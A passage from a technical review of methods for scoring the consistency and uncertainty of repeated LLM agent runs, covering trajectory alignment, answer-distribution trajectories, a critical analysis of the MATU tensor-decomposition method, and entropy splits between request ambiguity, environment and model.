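A classifier based on the shape of these trajectories predicted the failures of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with an AUROC of 0.89. But the method gave negative results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on reasoning from the model Qwen3-30B. In a companion paper, *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin derive the scores in two further ways, both from embeddings, and conclude that the signal depends on the model and the problem.

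It is also uncertain how well such scores capture abstraction. *Semantic Level of Detail in LLM Representations*, a project page about the same kind of scale, describes a classifier that sorted passages from scientific papers into three levels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.72. However, the labels came from the structure of the papers, and a rule that used only the section name scored 0.963. The classifier's score fell to 0.40, not far above guessing, when the influence of the section was removed. Labels from a language model gave a better result, 0.754, so the scale reflects more than section names. The same project found no correlation between correct answers and how often a model's reasoning jumped between levels (0.003 over 2,000 reasoning traces).

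Runs A and C would again be hard to distinguish, because a search for the wrong person is as specific as a search for the right one.

### How the likely answer changes

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, record what a model would answer at each stage of its reasoning. For a question Q and the first k tokens of reasoning, C₁ to C_k, they define

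p_k(a) = P(Y = a | Q, C₁, …, C_k),

the chance that the model will end with answer a. The sequence p₀, p₁, …, p_K is the answer-distribution trajectory. To estimate it, they stop the reasoning every 16 tokens and let the model finish 16 times from that point.

This record contains more information than the final answer or the entropy of the likely answers. Suppose a model starts with a 90% chance of answering 12 and a 10% chance of answering 18, and ends with the reverse. The entropy is 0.47 bits at both points, although the leading answer has changed. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues can use the full trajectory to count such switches, add up how far the probabilities move, and find the point after which one answer stays above 80%.

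Sixteen continuations give only a noisy estimate, though. If two answers stay tied at 50% throughout, two successive estimates of the same answer's probability will still differ by 0.14 on average. The reasoning would seem to keep shifting the probabilities and changing which answer leads, even though both stayed at 50%.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen models on four sets of maths and science questions and split the variance in each measure between models, question sets, combinations of the two, and a remainder. The remainder was the largest part for every measure, ranging from about half of the variance to 88%. It does not isolate variation between repeated runs, because they sampled one reasoning trace per question, which mixes differences between questions with the randomness of sampling.

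Their models used no tools, and every question had a short answer. Applying the method to an agent would require restoring the environment at each checkpoint, running the agent to the end many times, and recording outcomes instead of answers.

### Runs of different length

Runs A, B and C are easy to compare because each has four steps. Real runs often differ in length, and the result of a step-by-step comparison then depends on which steps are paired.

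The easiest way to compare two runs is to pair their steps by position. Yagubyan does this to compare arguments, and Abichandani and colleagues do it to compare meanings. But one extra step at the start can misalign every step after it. Suppose the agent in run D has to repeat its first search but otherwise follows run A, so that D's steps are search, search, read, search, answer. The edit distance between the runs is one insertion out of five steps, or 0.2, but pairing by position produces mismatches in three of the four pairs.

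Abichandani and colleagues add up the disagreement over the two runs, with later steps counting for less:

U = E[Σ_t γ^t d(a_t, a′_t)].

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and t starts at 0. If γ = 0.9 and each mismatch counts as a contradiction, the sum for A and D is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44. Four steps can produce at most 3.44, so a single repeated search accounts for most of the possible disagreement. A small network is trained to predict U, and the sums in its training data stop when the shorter run ends, so the longer run's extra steps add nothing to the sum.

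Edit distance avoids the first problem by inserting gaps wherever they make the total cost lowest. Raj and colleagues also use a softer version, the Global Alignment Kernel, which adds up every possible alignment π of the two runs according to its cost c(π):

k(τ,τ′) = Σ_π exp(−λc(π)).

When λ is large, the result depends almost entirely on the alignment that needs the least editing, so it is effectively the ordinary edit distance. When λ is close to 0, all alignments count equally, and the result depends only on the lengths of the runs. The softer version is useful because the paper's statistical test requires positive definiteness, a mathematical property that similarities based on plain edit distance may lack.

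*AgentDiff* (2026) compares runs before and after a known rewording of the request. It pairs steps by position to find the first difference, then counts how many consecutive steps match nothing later in the original run. The count is low for a short detour and high for a lasting change of course.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compare the entropy of two reasoning traces of different lengths by rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 and taking 101 evenly spaced values. This works for any two lengths but discards how many tokens the model took to reach each point. A model that settles on its answer after 50 of 100 tokens is therefore aligned with one that settles after 250 of 500.

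Other methods convert the reasoning into a graph. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a method that counts the edits needed to change one reasoning graph into another, and *GRUET* (2026) uses graphs to represent branches of reasoning at each turn.

### Different routes that are equally good

Even with good alignment, runs A and B are still 0.5 apart, even if both orders suit the task equally well. If an agent takes route A in five runs and route B in five others, 25 of the 45 possible pairs contain runs with different routes. The average distance is then 0.28, although the agent carries out each route perfectly every time.

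Raj and colleagues propose clustering the runs by similarity, treating each cluster as a strategy, and measuring consistency only within clusters. In this example, the distance within both clusters is 0. But five runs that break the same airline rule in the same way also form a cluster, so someone still has to check the outcomes. The method's statistical guarantees assume well-separated clusters with a growing number of runs in each, but Raj and colleagues ran each prompt only three times. When they tried the clustering, they concluded that function names alone were too coarse.

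Rabanser and colleagues let users decide whether to measure how similar the runs' paths are. They value similar paths when someone has to audit the process, but suggest dropping the measure for open-ended creative work.

*SWE-Trail* (2026) uses a language model to compare a successful and a failed attempt at the same coding issue and look for the earliest lasting difference that bears on the outcome, such as a different hypothesis about the bug. The model is instructed to ignore rewordings, harmless reordering and equivalent ways of reading a file, and not to claim that every difference caused the outcome.

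Hindsight could bias this judgement, since the model's input shows which attempt failed. *SWE-Trail* therefore adds a second stage that gives the model only the steps before the split and each attempt's next action, without the results or any label showing which attempt succeeded. This makes the judgement fairer, but only rerunning the agent from the split would show whether that action changed the agent's chances of success.

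### From a difference to its cause

Most of these representations detect differences without attributing them to anything:

| Representation | What it detects | What it can attribute without a further experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Action counts | A different mix of actions | Nothing |
| Edit distance | Different actions or a different order | Nothing |
| Distinct sequences | More than one path | Nothing |
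| Step embeddings | Different content in actions or observations | Nothing, unless the exact texts are available too |
| Abstraction scores | A different pattern of broad and detailed reasoning | Nothing |
| Answer distributions | A shift in the likely answers | The shift to the reasoning just before it |

The exact texts of two runs show where they first differ. If everything matches up to and including an action but the results that come back differ, the difference came from the tools or the user. If the results also match but the next action differs, the difference came from the model or the service running it. Embeddings alone can miss the first difference, because two texts with different names can have nearly the same embedding. This reasoning applies only to the first difference, since everything after it depends on what came before.

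Answer distributions work differently because building them already involves rerunning the model. The estimate at one checkpoint averages over everything the model might write next, while the estimate at the following checkpoint holds fixed the text written in between. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling noise can explain, that text caused the difference.

For the other representations, attribution has to come from a deliberate change. Raj and colleagues compare runs before the change (τ) with runs after it (τ̃), using a similarity measure k:

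MMD² = E[k(τ,τ′)] + E[k(τ̃,τ̃′)] − 2E[k(τ,τ̃)].

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the third subtracts twice the similarity across the groups. If the change has no effect on the trajectories, the result is 0. Ordinary variation between repeats therefore doesn't count as an effect of the change.

They present their methods as tools to "isolate where and why agents deviate". They tested GPT-5-mini in the Codex scaffold and Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold, with reworded requests and altered task environments.

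The claim about "where" partly holds up. Raj and colleagues give later edits more weight and see how the similarity score changes. In one altered version of SWE-bench Verified, the agent had to fetch the bug description from an issue tracker. Codex's score rose from 0.584 to 0.736 with the weighting, so the edits were mostly early in the runs. But some early differences were inevitable, because the agent had to start by fetching the issue.

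The evidence is weaker for OpenHands on Spider2-DBT, a data-transformation benchmark. The weighting lowered the score from 0.431 to 0.358, and Raj and colleagues infer that the agent diverged late, while it was aggregating results. But on a scale from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at the end, the average position of its edits was 0.481, about what evenly spread edits would give. A list of function names also can't show that the agent was aggregating results.

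Raj and colleagues explained why runs differed by making deliberate changes and reading what the agents wrote. When a function-calling benchmark required output in XML instead of JSON (two formats for structured data), the accuracy of OpenHands fell to 0.001, and its similarity scores were low, at 0.601 for action counts and 0.571 for order. They first thought this pattern suggested that the agent had built-in assumptions about parsing JSON. When they read the outputs, they found that Kimi-K2 was writing broken XML, with mismatched tags and missing brackets. The trajectory scores fit both explanations, even though the two faults need different repairs.

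## How does tensor decomposition score repeated runs, and does it separate sources?

Most methods compare runs two at a time. Chen and colleagues' method, MATU (Multi-Agent Tensor Uncertainty), analyses all the runs of a task together and produces one uncertainty score, U. It approximates the runs with a set of shared patterns, and U measures how much of the runs those patterns fail to reproduce. They claim in their abstract that MATU can "disentangle and quantify" the sources of uncertainty, which would go beyond detecting that runs differ.

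### From ten runs to one score

MATU is meant for multi-agent systems, in which several agents work on a task by exchanging messages. It first runs such a system on the same task ten times. The agents' roles, models and instructions stay fixed and the temperature is 0.9, so the runs differ mainly because of random sampling.

An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, then turns each step of each run into a list of 256 numbers. A step is a message from an agent or a result from a tool. If an agent takes six steps in a run, its lists form a matrix with six rows and 256 columns. Two agents and ten runs give twenty matrices.

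A stack of matrices of the same size is a tensor, which is a table with three or more dimensions. Here the matrices have different numbers of rows because some runs take more steps than others, so the stack is called a ragged tensor. A technique called PARAFAC2 approximates all the matrices in the stack with a chosen number of shared patterns, R, known as the rank. The reconstruction error at rank R is

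L_R = ‖X − X̂_R‖,

where X is the data, X̂_R is the approximation, and ‖…‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. MATU repeats this for every rank from 1 to a maximum and adds up the errors:

U = L_1 + L_2 + … + L_Rmax.

The score is based on the idea that consistent runs should have a lot in common, so a few patterns should be enough to reproduce them. If the reconstruction errors stay large as the number of patterns grows, Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of uncertainty.

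The definition of the error varies. The paper's main text uses the formula above, an appendix uses the squared error, and the released software, *MATU*, sums 1 − fit over the ranks up to a default maximum of 50. Fit usually means the proportion of the total sum of squares that the patterns reproduce, so 1 − fit is the squared error divided by that total. Without this division, the error would grow with the number of steps, because embeddings usually all have about the same length.

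### The PARAFAC2 equations

Chen and colleagues print the approximation in a simplified form:

X ≈ Σ_r λ_r u_r⁽¹⁾ ⊗ u_r⁽²⁾ ⊗ u_r⁽³⁾.

Each pattern r is a product of three lists of numbers, one for each dimension of the tensor, multiplied by a weight λ. As written, this is ordinary PARAFAC, an older technique that uses the same list of step values for every matrix, so it can't be applied to runs of different lengths, such as one with six steps and another with nine.

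Harshman (1972), in *PARAFAC2*, proposed a model without this restriction, originally for tables of sums and products computed from the data. Kiers, ten Berge and Bro (1999), in *PARAFAC2*, showed how to fit it to the data directly. For matrix number k, their equation is

X_k = F_k D_k Aᵀ + R_k, where F_kᵀF_k is the same for every k.

All the matrices share A, which has one column per pattern. In MATU, each column is a direction in the embedding space. D_k contains the weight of each pattern in matrix k, F_k describes how strongly each pattern appears at each step, and R_k is the part left over. The condition on F_kᵀF_k keeps the overlap between patterns constant across matrices. Without it, many sets of patterns would fit equally well.

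Suppose every step in a task is either solving, with the embedding (1, 0), or checking, with the embedding (0, 1). One run has two solving steps and one checking step, and another has four solving steps and two checking steps. PARAFAC2 reproduces both runs exactly with two patterns. The weights for solving and checking are √2 and 1 in the short run, and 2 and √2 in the long one. The extra length increases the weights but adds no error, which is an advantage when some runs are just wordier than others.

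To fit the model, Kiers and colleagues write F_k as P_kF. F is a small matrix that all the runs share, and P_k has one row per step and R columns, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The aim is to minimise

Σ_k ‖X_k − P_k F D_k Aᵀ‖².

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Hold F, D_k and A fixed and find the best P_k for each matrix. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives F D_k Aᵀ X_kᵀ = U_k Δ_k V_kᵀ, and the best choice is P_k = V_k U_kᵀ.
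2. Hold every P_k fixed and improve F, D_k and A by applying ordinary PARAFAC to the matrices P_kᵀX_k. These all have R rows, however long the original runs were.

*SPARTan* (2017), which Chen and colleagues cite for the technique, describes the same procedure. The error never rises from one round to the next, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best, so Kiers and colleagues recommend several random starts. By default, the MATU software uses one starting seed and 25 rounds per rank. The *Parafac2* routine in TensorLy, a library the software requires, allows up to 2,000 rounds by default. If 25 rounds are too few for some tasks, U will include error from unfinished fitting as well as from the runs.

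### Agents and runs share one index

Chen and colleagues describe the three dimensions of their tensor as steps, agents and runs. The 256 embedding numbers form a fourth, but standard PARAFAC2 has only three dimensions, which are the rows, the columns and the index k. Agent and run therefore have to share k, so the model has a separate set of weights for each agent in each run, such as one for the assistant in run 1 and another for the assistant in run 2.

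The model has no term that distinguishes an agent that is erratic in general from a run in which everything went differently, which matters for the claim that it separates sources. An analyst could look for such effects afterwards by comparing the weights in D_k across agents and runs, but U doesn't include this comparison. The MATH result files in the software package also have "Assistonly" in their names, which suggests that they cover only one of the two agents.

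### Runs shorter than the rank

P_k can have R orthogonal columns only if it has at least R rows. If an agent sends six messages in a run, the condition can be met only for ranks up to 6, but the software's default maximum rank is 50.

The software could handle this by stopping at the length of the shortest run, letting the columns overlap, or adding rows of zeros. Kiers and colleagues prove that the best possible fit depends on each matrix X_k only through X_kᵀX_k. Rows of zeros leave this product unchanged, so adding them disrupts the data least. The package's README gives no rule for short runs, and the paper doesn't state its maximum rank. The choice of method could affect the scores, particularly for tasks that the agents finish in a few messages.

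### Tests on three multi-agent systems

Chen and colleagues tested MATU on three systems whose agents communicate in different ways. In Camel, one agent in the role of a user and another in the role of an assistant take turns. In AutoGen, a central agent assigns work to the others. AnyMac chooses the next agent as the task develops.

The tasks came from MATH (competition maths problems), MoreHopQA (questions that require combining several facts) and MMLU (a general knowledge test, excluding its maths subjects). The models were GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, all from 2024 and well behind the strongest models of 2026. GPT-5 judged whether the final answers were correct.

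The baselines were:

- Eigv(Agre), which uses a classifier to check whether the answers from different runs imply each other. One version compares only the final answers and another compares the whole conversations.
- P(true), which asks the model itself whether its answer is right.
- SAUP, which combines the uncertainty of individual steps. It needs the model's token probabilities, so it could not be used with GPT-4o.

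The table shows MATU's AUROC, with the best baseline in brackets.

| System and tasks | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel, MATH | 0.68 (0.58) | 0.71 (0.68) | 0.74 (0.56) |
| Camel, MoreHopQA | 0.56 (0.55) | 0.65 (0.58) | 0.63 (0.57) |
| Camel, MMLU | 0.56 (0.54) | 0.71 (0.68) | 0.71 (0.62) |
| AutoGen, MATH | 0.66 (0.61) | 0.71 (0.65) | 0.75 (0.63) |
| AutoGen, MoreHopQA | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.64 (0.58) | 0.60 (0.55) |
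| AutoGen, MMLU | 0.63 (0.60) | 0.73 (0.72) | 0.60 (0.58) |
| AnyMac, MATH | 0.67 (0.64) | 0.70 (0.66) | 0.71 (0.66) |
| AnyMac, MoreHopQA | 0.57 (0.55) | 0.65 (0.62) | 0.63 (0.62) |
| AnyMac, MMLU | 0.59 (0.56) | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.55 (0.54) |

MATU came first in all 27 comparisons, which would be very surprising if it had no advantage. But the advantage is usually small, with a median margin of 0.03 over the best baseline and a range of 0.008 to 0.17. MATU did best on MATH, with an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 on MMLU and 0.61 on MoreHopQA.

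The paper gives no error bars. The two samples in the software package contain 400 tasks each, which gives an AUROC near 0.7 a standard error of roughly 0.03. The methods were scored on the same tasks, so the standard error of the difference between two methods is probably smaller. The fitting also adds some noise. The developers repeated the analysis for Camel, MATH and Qwen2.5-7B and got an AUROC of 0.7205, compared with 0.7089 in the paper. *MATU* attributes the change to normal variation between fits. Two of the 27 margins are smaller than that change.

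### What counts as a failure

AUROC depends on what counts as a failure. By default, the software counts a task as a failure if any of its ten runs gave a wrong answer. Its sample for AutoGen, MMLU and Qwen2.5-7B reproduces the published AUROC of 0.7315, presumably under this rule.

The rule is strict because a task counts as a success only if all ten runs reach the right answer. If a system has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the task has a 65% chance of counting as an error. The rule also helps any score that measures disagreement, because the runs agree on the answer in every task counted as a success. It helps both Eigv(Agre) and MATU, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect. But their figures are not comparable with AUROCs for predicting whether a single run will fail, such as those that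 Oh and colleagues reported.

Chen and colleagues also report AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. To draw this curve, an evaluator discards the most uncertain tasks first and records the accuracy on the rest. An uninformative score has an AUARC about equal to the overall accuracy. For Camel on MATH with Qwen2.5-7B, the overall accuracy was 0.84 and MATU's AUARC was 0.91, so discarding tasks with a high U raised the accuracy on the rest.

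With Camel on MMLU, every method's AUARC for GPT-4o was between 0.32 and 0.34, and the AUROCs were not far above 0.5. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's answers must have been marked correct only about a third of the time. This is odd, because the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had AUARCs between 0.77 and 0.87 on the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues don't explain the gap. It could come from the prompts, the choice of questions or the grading, and until someone finds out which, the GPT-4o figures for Camel on MMLU deserve little weight.

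### Tools, ablations and model selection

In one experiment, the agents worked on programming problems from HumanEval and could use a tool, a Python interpreter, to run their code. MATU again beat the baselines, but Chen and colleagues tested only Llama 3 and show the results in a chart without exact figures. Ten runs of a short programming exercise are also very different from the long sequences of searches and edits a coding agent makes in a real repository.

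They then varied parts of the method, using Camel, MATH and GPT-4o. Larger embedding models improved the scores only slightly. Performance rose sharply as the embeddings grew from 32 to 256 dimensions, then levelled off. Replacing the embeddings with either of two measures of similarity between runs made the results worse, but these versions still used tensor decomposition. None of the tests compared PARAFAC2 with a simpler score from the same embeddings, such as the average distance between runs, so they don't show how much the decomposition contributes.

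Chen and colleagues also used U to choose between models. For each MATH problem, they ran Camel with four small models and kept the answer from the model with the lowest U. This was more accurate than choosing a model at random, by P(true) or by SAUP. It takes 40 runs to answer each question, ten per model. They did not compare it with two obvious alternatives: always using the model with the best overall accuracy, and taking the most common answer from all 40 runs.

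### Reconstruction error and variance

In an appendix to their paper, Chen and colleagues argue that the squared reconstruction error is a form of variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. They treat the low-rank approximation as the mean, or "consensus", of the runs and conclude that the squared error is equivalent to the sum of squared deviations from it. On a web page about the method, they call the leftover part "exactly variance".

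A low-rank approximation differs from a mean, however, as a few small examples (not from the paper) show. They use ordinary low-rank approximation, the simplest relative of PARAFAC2, which stacks all the steps of all the runs into one matrix and finds the R patterns that best reproduce it, without PARAFAC2's condition on F_kᵀF_k. Kiers and colleagues show that the error of this approximation is never larger than that of PARAFAC2 with the same number of patterns.

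Suppose ten runs have one step each, and each embedding has length 1. If all ten embeddings are identical, one pattern reproduces them with an error of 0, whether the runs are all correct or all wrong.

Now suppose that five runs point in one direction and five in another at right angles to it, as two incompatible answers might. The total sum of squares is 10, and one pattern can reproduce only half of it, so the error is √5. With two patterns, the error falls to 0. But the runs are still evenly split, and their variance hasn't changed. Each run is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the mean, for a sum of 5.

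The table compares the squared error with the sum of squared deviations from the mean run. Its last row uses the earlier run with two solving steps and one checking step, repeated ten times.

| Ten runs | Squared deviations from the mean | Squared error, rank 1 | Squared error, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step each, all identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step each, split five and five | 5 | 5 | 0 |
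| One step each, split nine and one | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Three steps each, all identical | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The two quantities agree at rank 1 for the even split, but not for the uneven one. At rank 2 the error is 0 in every row. Real PARAFAC2 behaves the same way if each run in the even split has two steps instead of one, both pointing in that run's direction. Two patterns then reproduce all ten runs exactly, although half the runs contradict the other half.

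The appendix's wording has a basis in statistics, where "unexplained variance" means the variation that the patterns chosen for a low-rank approximation don't capture. But if those patterns include both of two competing answers, the disagreement between the answers counts as explained.

### Variety within a run

The last row of the table shows a bigger problem. All ten runs are identical, so the variance between them is 0, yet the squared error at rank 1 is 10. All of this error arises because each run both solves and checks, and one pattern can reproduce the solving steps but not the checking steps.

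It is possible to work out what the sum over ranks measures in this simple setting. Arrange the patterns from the largest to the smallest, and let s_r be the share of the total sum of squares that pattern r reproduces. At ranks 1 to r − 1, pattern r is missing from the approximation, so its share counts as error r − 1 times. With the software's definition of the score, and a maximum rank high enough to include every pattern,

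U = Σ_r (r − 1)s_r.

U measures how many patterns it takes to describe all the steps together, whether the steps vary between runs or within them. For the one-step runs split evenly between two answers, U is 0.5. For ten identical runs with five steps at right angles to each other, each pattern has a share of 1/5 and U is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2, which is four times as high even though the agent does the same thing in every run.

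Real embeddings are less extreme, since the steps of one task usually have much in common. This may explain MATU's low score in a case that Chen and colleagues describe, in which Camel had to find the distance between the two points where a parabola meets a line. All ten runs reached the right answer, √10, but some corrected a mistake on the way and others took many more steps. On a normalised scale, MATU's score was 0.05, compared with 0.88 for SAUP. Chen and colleagues conclude that MATU filters out differences in wording and length. That is plausible, and the earlier example with 3 and 6 steps shows how PARAFAC2 can do it. But every step in those runs concerned the same parabola and line, so the embeddings probably varied little, which would also keep the score low.

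Variety within runs could also help explain why U predicts errors. Harder problems may need more kinds of reasoning, and systems fail on them more often. U would then be a useful measure of difficulty even if the differences between runs added nothing to it. Computing U from one run of each task instead of ten would test this. The calculation is quick because PARAFAC2 reduces to ordinary principal component analysis when there is only one matrix, as Kiers and colleagues note. If the AUROC hardly changed, the other nine runs would be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues did not test this single-run baseline or another useful one, the number of steps.

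### The order of steps

MATU stores the steps of each run in order, and Chen and colleagues mention differences in order as something the tensor should capture. However, reordering the steps within a run doesn't change the score. As noted above, the best fit depends on each matrix only through X_kᵀX_k, which is a sum with one term per step and so is the same in any order.

Runs A and B in the earlier customer look-up example differ only in the order of their actions. If their steps contain the same texts, replacing five of ten copies of run A with copies of run B leaves the best fit unchanged at every rank. In practice, an agent that searches twice before reading will probably write different later messages, so order may have some indirect effect on U. But if an agent checks a customer's identity after changing her booking instead of before, and the messages are otherwise the same, U will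 not reflect the difference.

### One component in one problem

The paper defines U as a single value that measures the "overall uncertainty" of a set of trajectories, so U can't by itself show how much each source contributed. If any part of MATU separates sources, it must be the patterns that PARAFAC2 finds, which Chen and colleagues call components.

The evidence is one problem from MATH, which asks for the sum of all possible values of the digits A, B and C in three-digit numbers that satisfy a condition in base 4 and base 9. The agents found the valid combinations, but in some runs they added up the digits of every combination instead of counting each possible value once. One wrong run got 22, while a correct run got 10.

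Chen and colleagues found a component that was stronger in the wrong runs. The assistant's weight on it was 2.33 in one wrong run, 1.83 in another and 0.57 in a correct one. The average over the wrong runs was 1.15, which is 2.29 times the average of 0.50 over the correct runs. They call this preliminary evidence that researchers can use components to locate recurring failures, and leave a larger study to future work.

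That modest description fits the evidence better than the abstract does. The idea is good, because if a component reliably marked a particular mistake, a developer would know where to look. But there are three reasons to doubt this example.

Choosing a component after seeing which runs failed makes a chance match likely, because at higher ranks there are dozens of components and only ten runs. If each component had a 5% chance of matching by luck, a search through 20 independent components would have a 64% chance of finding at least one match. Chen and colleagues don't state how many components they examined.

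The components may also be unstable. Harshman found in computer experiments that PARAFAC2 recovers a unique set of patterns only if the analyst asks for no more patterns than the data contain. With more patterns, different sets fit equally well, so a component found at rank 20 might not appear in another fit. Harshman also shows that the sign of one matrix's weight on a pattern can be reversed without changing the fit, as long as the signs of that matrix's weights on all overlapping patterns are reversed too. Averages such as 1.15 and 0.50 are therefore meaningful only if the software chooses signs consistently, for instance by requiring every weight to be positive.

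Even a stable component would describe a mistake without identifying its source. The agents may have added the wrong numbers because the question is awkwardly worded, because the model tends to misread such questions, or because an unlucky token early in the run led to the wrong sum. All three would produce the same messages and therefore the same component. Because the question, models and roles are fixed, no comparison in the data can distinguish these explanations.

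### A change of prompts

Chen and colleagues come closest to such a comparison in an experiment they present as a test on unfamiliar data. They gave Qwen2.5-7B agents instructions written for maths problems, then asked them MMLU questions on other subjects. The average normalised U was 0.92, compared with 0.13 when the instructions suited the questions. SAUP's averages were 0.46 and 0.29. With the wrong instructions, MATU's AUROC was 0.68, still above the best baseline's 0.64.

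The researchers introduced the cause here themselves, and U responded strongly, which supports using the method to flag problems. But U doesn't separate the sources of uncertainty. A high value could equally come from a hard question, a faulty tool or a long and varied run, so someone who saw only the 0.92 would have no reason to suspect the instructions.

*Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multiple Uncertainty Sources* (2026) presents a related method that uses tensor decomposition to separate the information shared by several uncertainty signals for a model's answers from the information unique to each. The analysis represents each signal as a separate matrix, so the method can relate its results to particular signals. But the signals are different ways of detecting uncertainty, not causes of it, and the method finally merges them into one measure.

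### An experiment with known causes

To show that components separate sources, researchers would have to introduce known causes one at a time and check whether different components respond. They could start with a task that uses simulated tools and a scripted user, and collect 50 runs under each of four conditions:

| Condition | What changes between runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Only the model's random sampling |
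| Request | Sampling, and the wording of the request |
| Tool | Sampling, and whether a tool returns an error |
| Agent | Sampling, and which model plays one of the agents |

PARAFAC2 would analyse half of the runs from all four conditions together, without condition labels. The researchers would then look up the conditions and choose the component that best identifies runs with tool errors, another for reworded requests and a third for the change of model. They would fix these choices before testing them on the remaining runs, and then on new tasks. A component for tool errors should have a high weight in runs with a tool error and an ordinary weight in runs with a reworded request.

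A simple classifier trained on the average embedding of each run would be a fair baseline. Tool errors leave obvious traces in the text, such as an error message, so detecting them wouldn't show that tensor decomposition is necessary. Detecting the change of wording or model would be a harder test. Runs with two causes at once, such as a vague request that leads the agent to call a tool that then fails, would show whether the components still respond separately.

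To test the claim that the method also quantifies the sources, the researchers could introduce tool errors in 10%, 30% and 50% of the runs and check whether the estimated contribution of tool errors rises accordingly. They would also have to account for overlap between patterns, because PARAFAC2 doesn't require them to be at right angles. If two patterns each contribute a sum of squares of 1 and their overlap is 0.6, together they produce 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2. The extra 1.2 belongs to neither pattern alone, so any division into percentages would need a rule for sharing it.

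## Can uncertainty be assigned to the request, the model or the environment?

Running an agent many times on the same request shows how much its answers vary, but not whether they vary because the request is vague or because the model lacks knowledge.

One customer writes "move me to Friday". She could mean 12 June or 19 June, so the agent picks each date half the time. Another customer asks whether he can change his basic economy ticket. His question is clear, but the agent has never seen the airline's policy, so it answers yes half the time and no the other half.

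Entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each answer. Both messages produce a 50/50 split, so each has an entropy of one bit, and ten thousand more runs would only confirm this. Telling them apart requires changing the request. If the first customer adds "I mean the 12th", the agent picks 12 June every time and the entropy falls to 0. If the second adds "I mean the ticket for my flight to Lisbon", the agent keeps guessing and the entropy stays at one bit.

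A model's token probabilities, like its answers, don't show whether uncertainty comes from the request or the model. Ou and colleagues point out that the input and the parameters both influence those probabilities, so a wide spread can come from a vague request or from a gap in what the model learned.

### Splitting the entropy

Let Y be the answer and C a clarification of the request. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

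H(Y) = I(Y;C) + E_C[H(Y|C)].

The last term, the expected conditional entropy, is the average entropy that remains after a clarification. The mutual information I(Y;C) is the average entropy that the clarification removes.

Many requests contain both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a customer asks what a bag costs. If she means a cabin bag, the agent knows it is free. If she means a checked bag, the agent guesses, and is equally likely to say $30 or $40. If both readings are equally likely, the probabilities are 0.5 for "free", 0.25 for $30 and 0.25 for $40.

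| | "Move me to Friday" | Basic economy question | Bag question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |
| Mutual information with the clarification | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Expected conditional entropy | 0 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended this split to language models. One language model writes several clarified versions of a question, and the model under study answers each version ten times. A language model then groups answers that mean the same thing, so differences in wording don't count as disagreement.

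The formula has the same form as the earlier one, which varied the parameters and used mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues keep the parameters fixed and vary the request, so mutual information measures the request's ambiguity. Their method therefore works with a single deployed model.

They tested it with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. The mutual information identified the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for the entropy of answers to the original question. This is good evidence that changing the request adds information that repeating it does not. The AUROC rose to 0.898 when people's clarifications replaced the language model's, so finding the possible readings is a large part of the difficulty. Some ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent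 only after reading a Wikipedia page or two.

The results were better on AmbigInst, a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions that Hou and colleagues created. They were 0.813 with a language model's clarifications and 0.967 with the correct ones.

Clarifications can also reveal ambiguity that does not show up in repeated runs. If the agent always takes "Friday" to mean the next one, its answers to the original message have zero entropy, but clarified versions naming each possible date would produce different bookings. Clarifications can also overstate ambiguity, because the clarifying model can generate readings that no customer would intend.

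An evaluator still needs to run each version of the request several times. With only one answer per version, each version would have zero entropy, and the formula would count all the disagreement as ambiguity. The basic economy question would then look as ambiguous as the Friday request.

Hou and colleagues say that the remaining entropy estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and that even then this departs from the usual definition. For an agent, the remaining entropy also includes the effects of random sampling and of any tools that respond differently from run to run.

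### Adding the environment

An evaluator can separate the environment in the same way, by varying it deliberately. If E is the state of the environment, such as which flights have seats, then

H(Y) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;E|C) + H(Y|C,E).

The three terms represent uncertainty from the request, the environment and everything else, including the model. Estimating them requires running the agent on every combination of clarification and environment, using simulated tools to hold each environment fixed. With three clarifications, three environments and ten repeats of each combination, one task would take 90 runs.

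Even with exact figures, the uncertainty may not divide uniquely among the sources. Suppose the customer is equally likely to want a flight on 12 or 19 June, and only one of the two flights has seats, with equal probability for each. The booking succeeds only if the flight on the date she wants has seats. Let Y now be success or failure, which has an entropy of one bit.

Knowing only the date she wants leaves the chance of success at 50%, and so does knowing only which flight has seats. Knowing both determines the result. The formula above takes the request first, so it assigns 0 bits to the request and one bit to the environment. Taking the environment first reverses these values. As with interactions in variance, any division between the two would be arbitrary.

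Few methods are this complete. Oh and colleagues note that most work on language models measures only how uncertain the answer to a given question is, and that few methods also account for ambiguity in the question.

### Reading the disagreement

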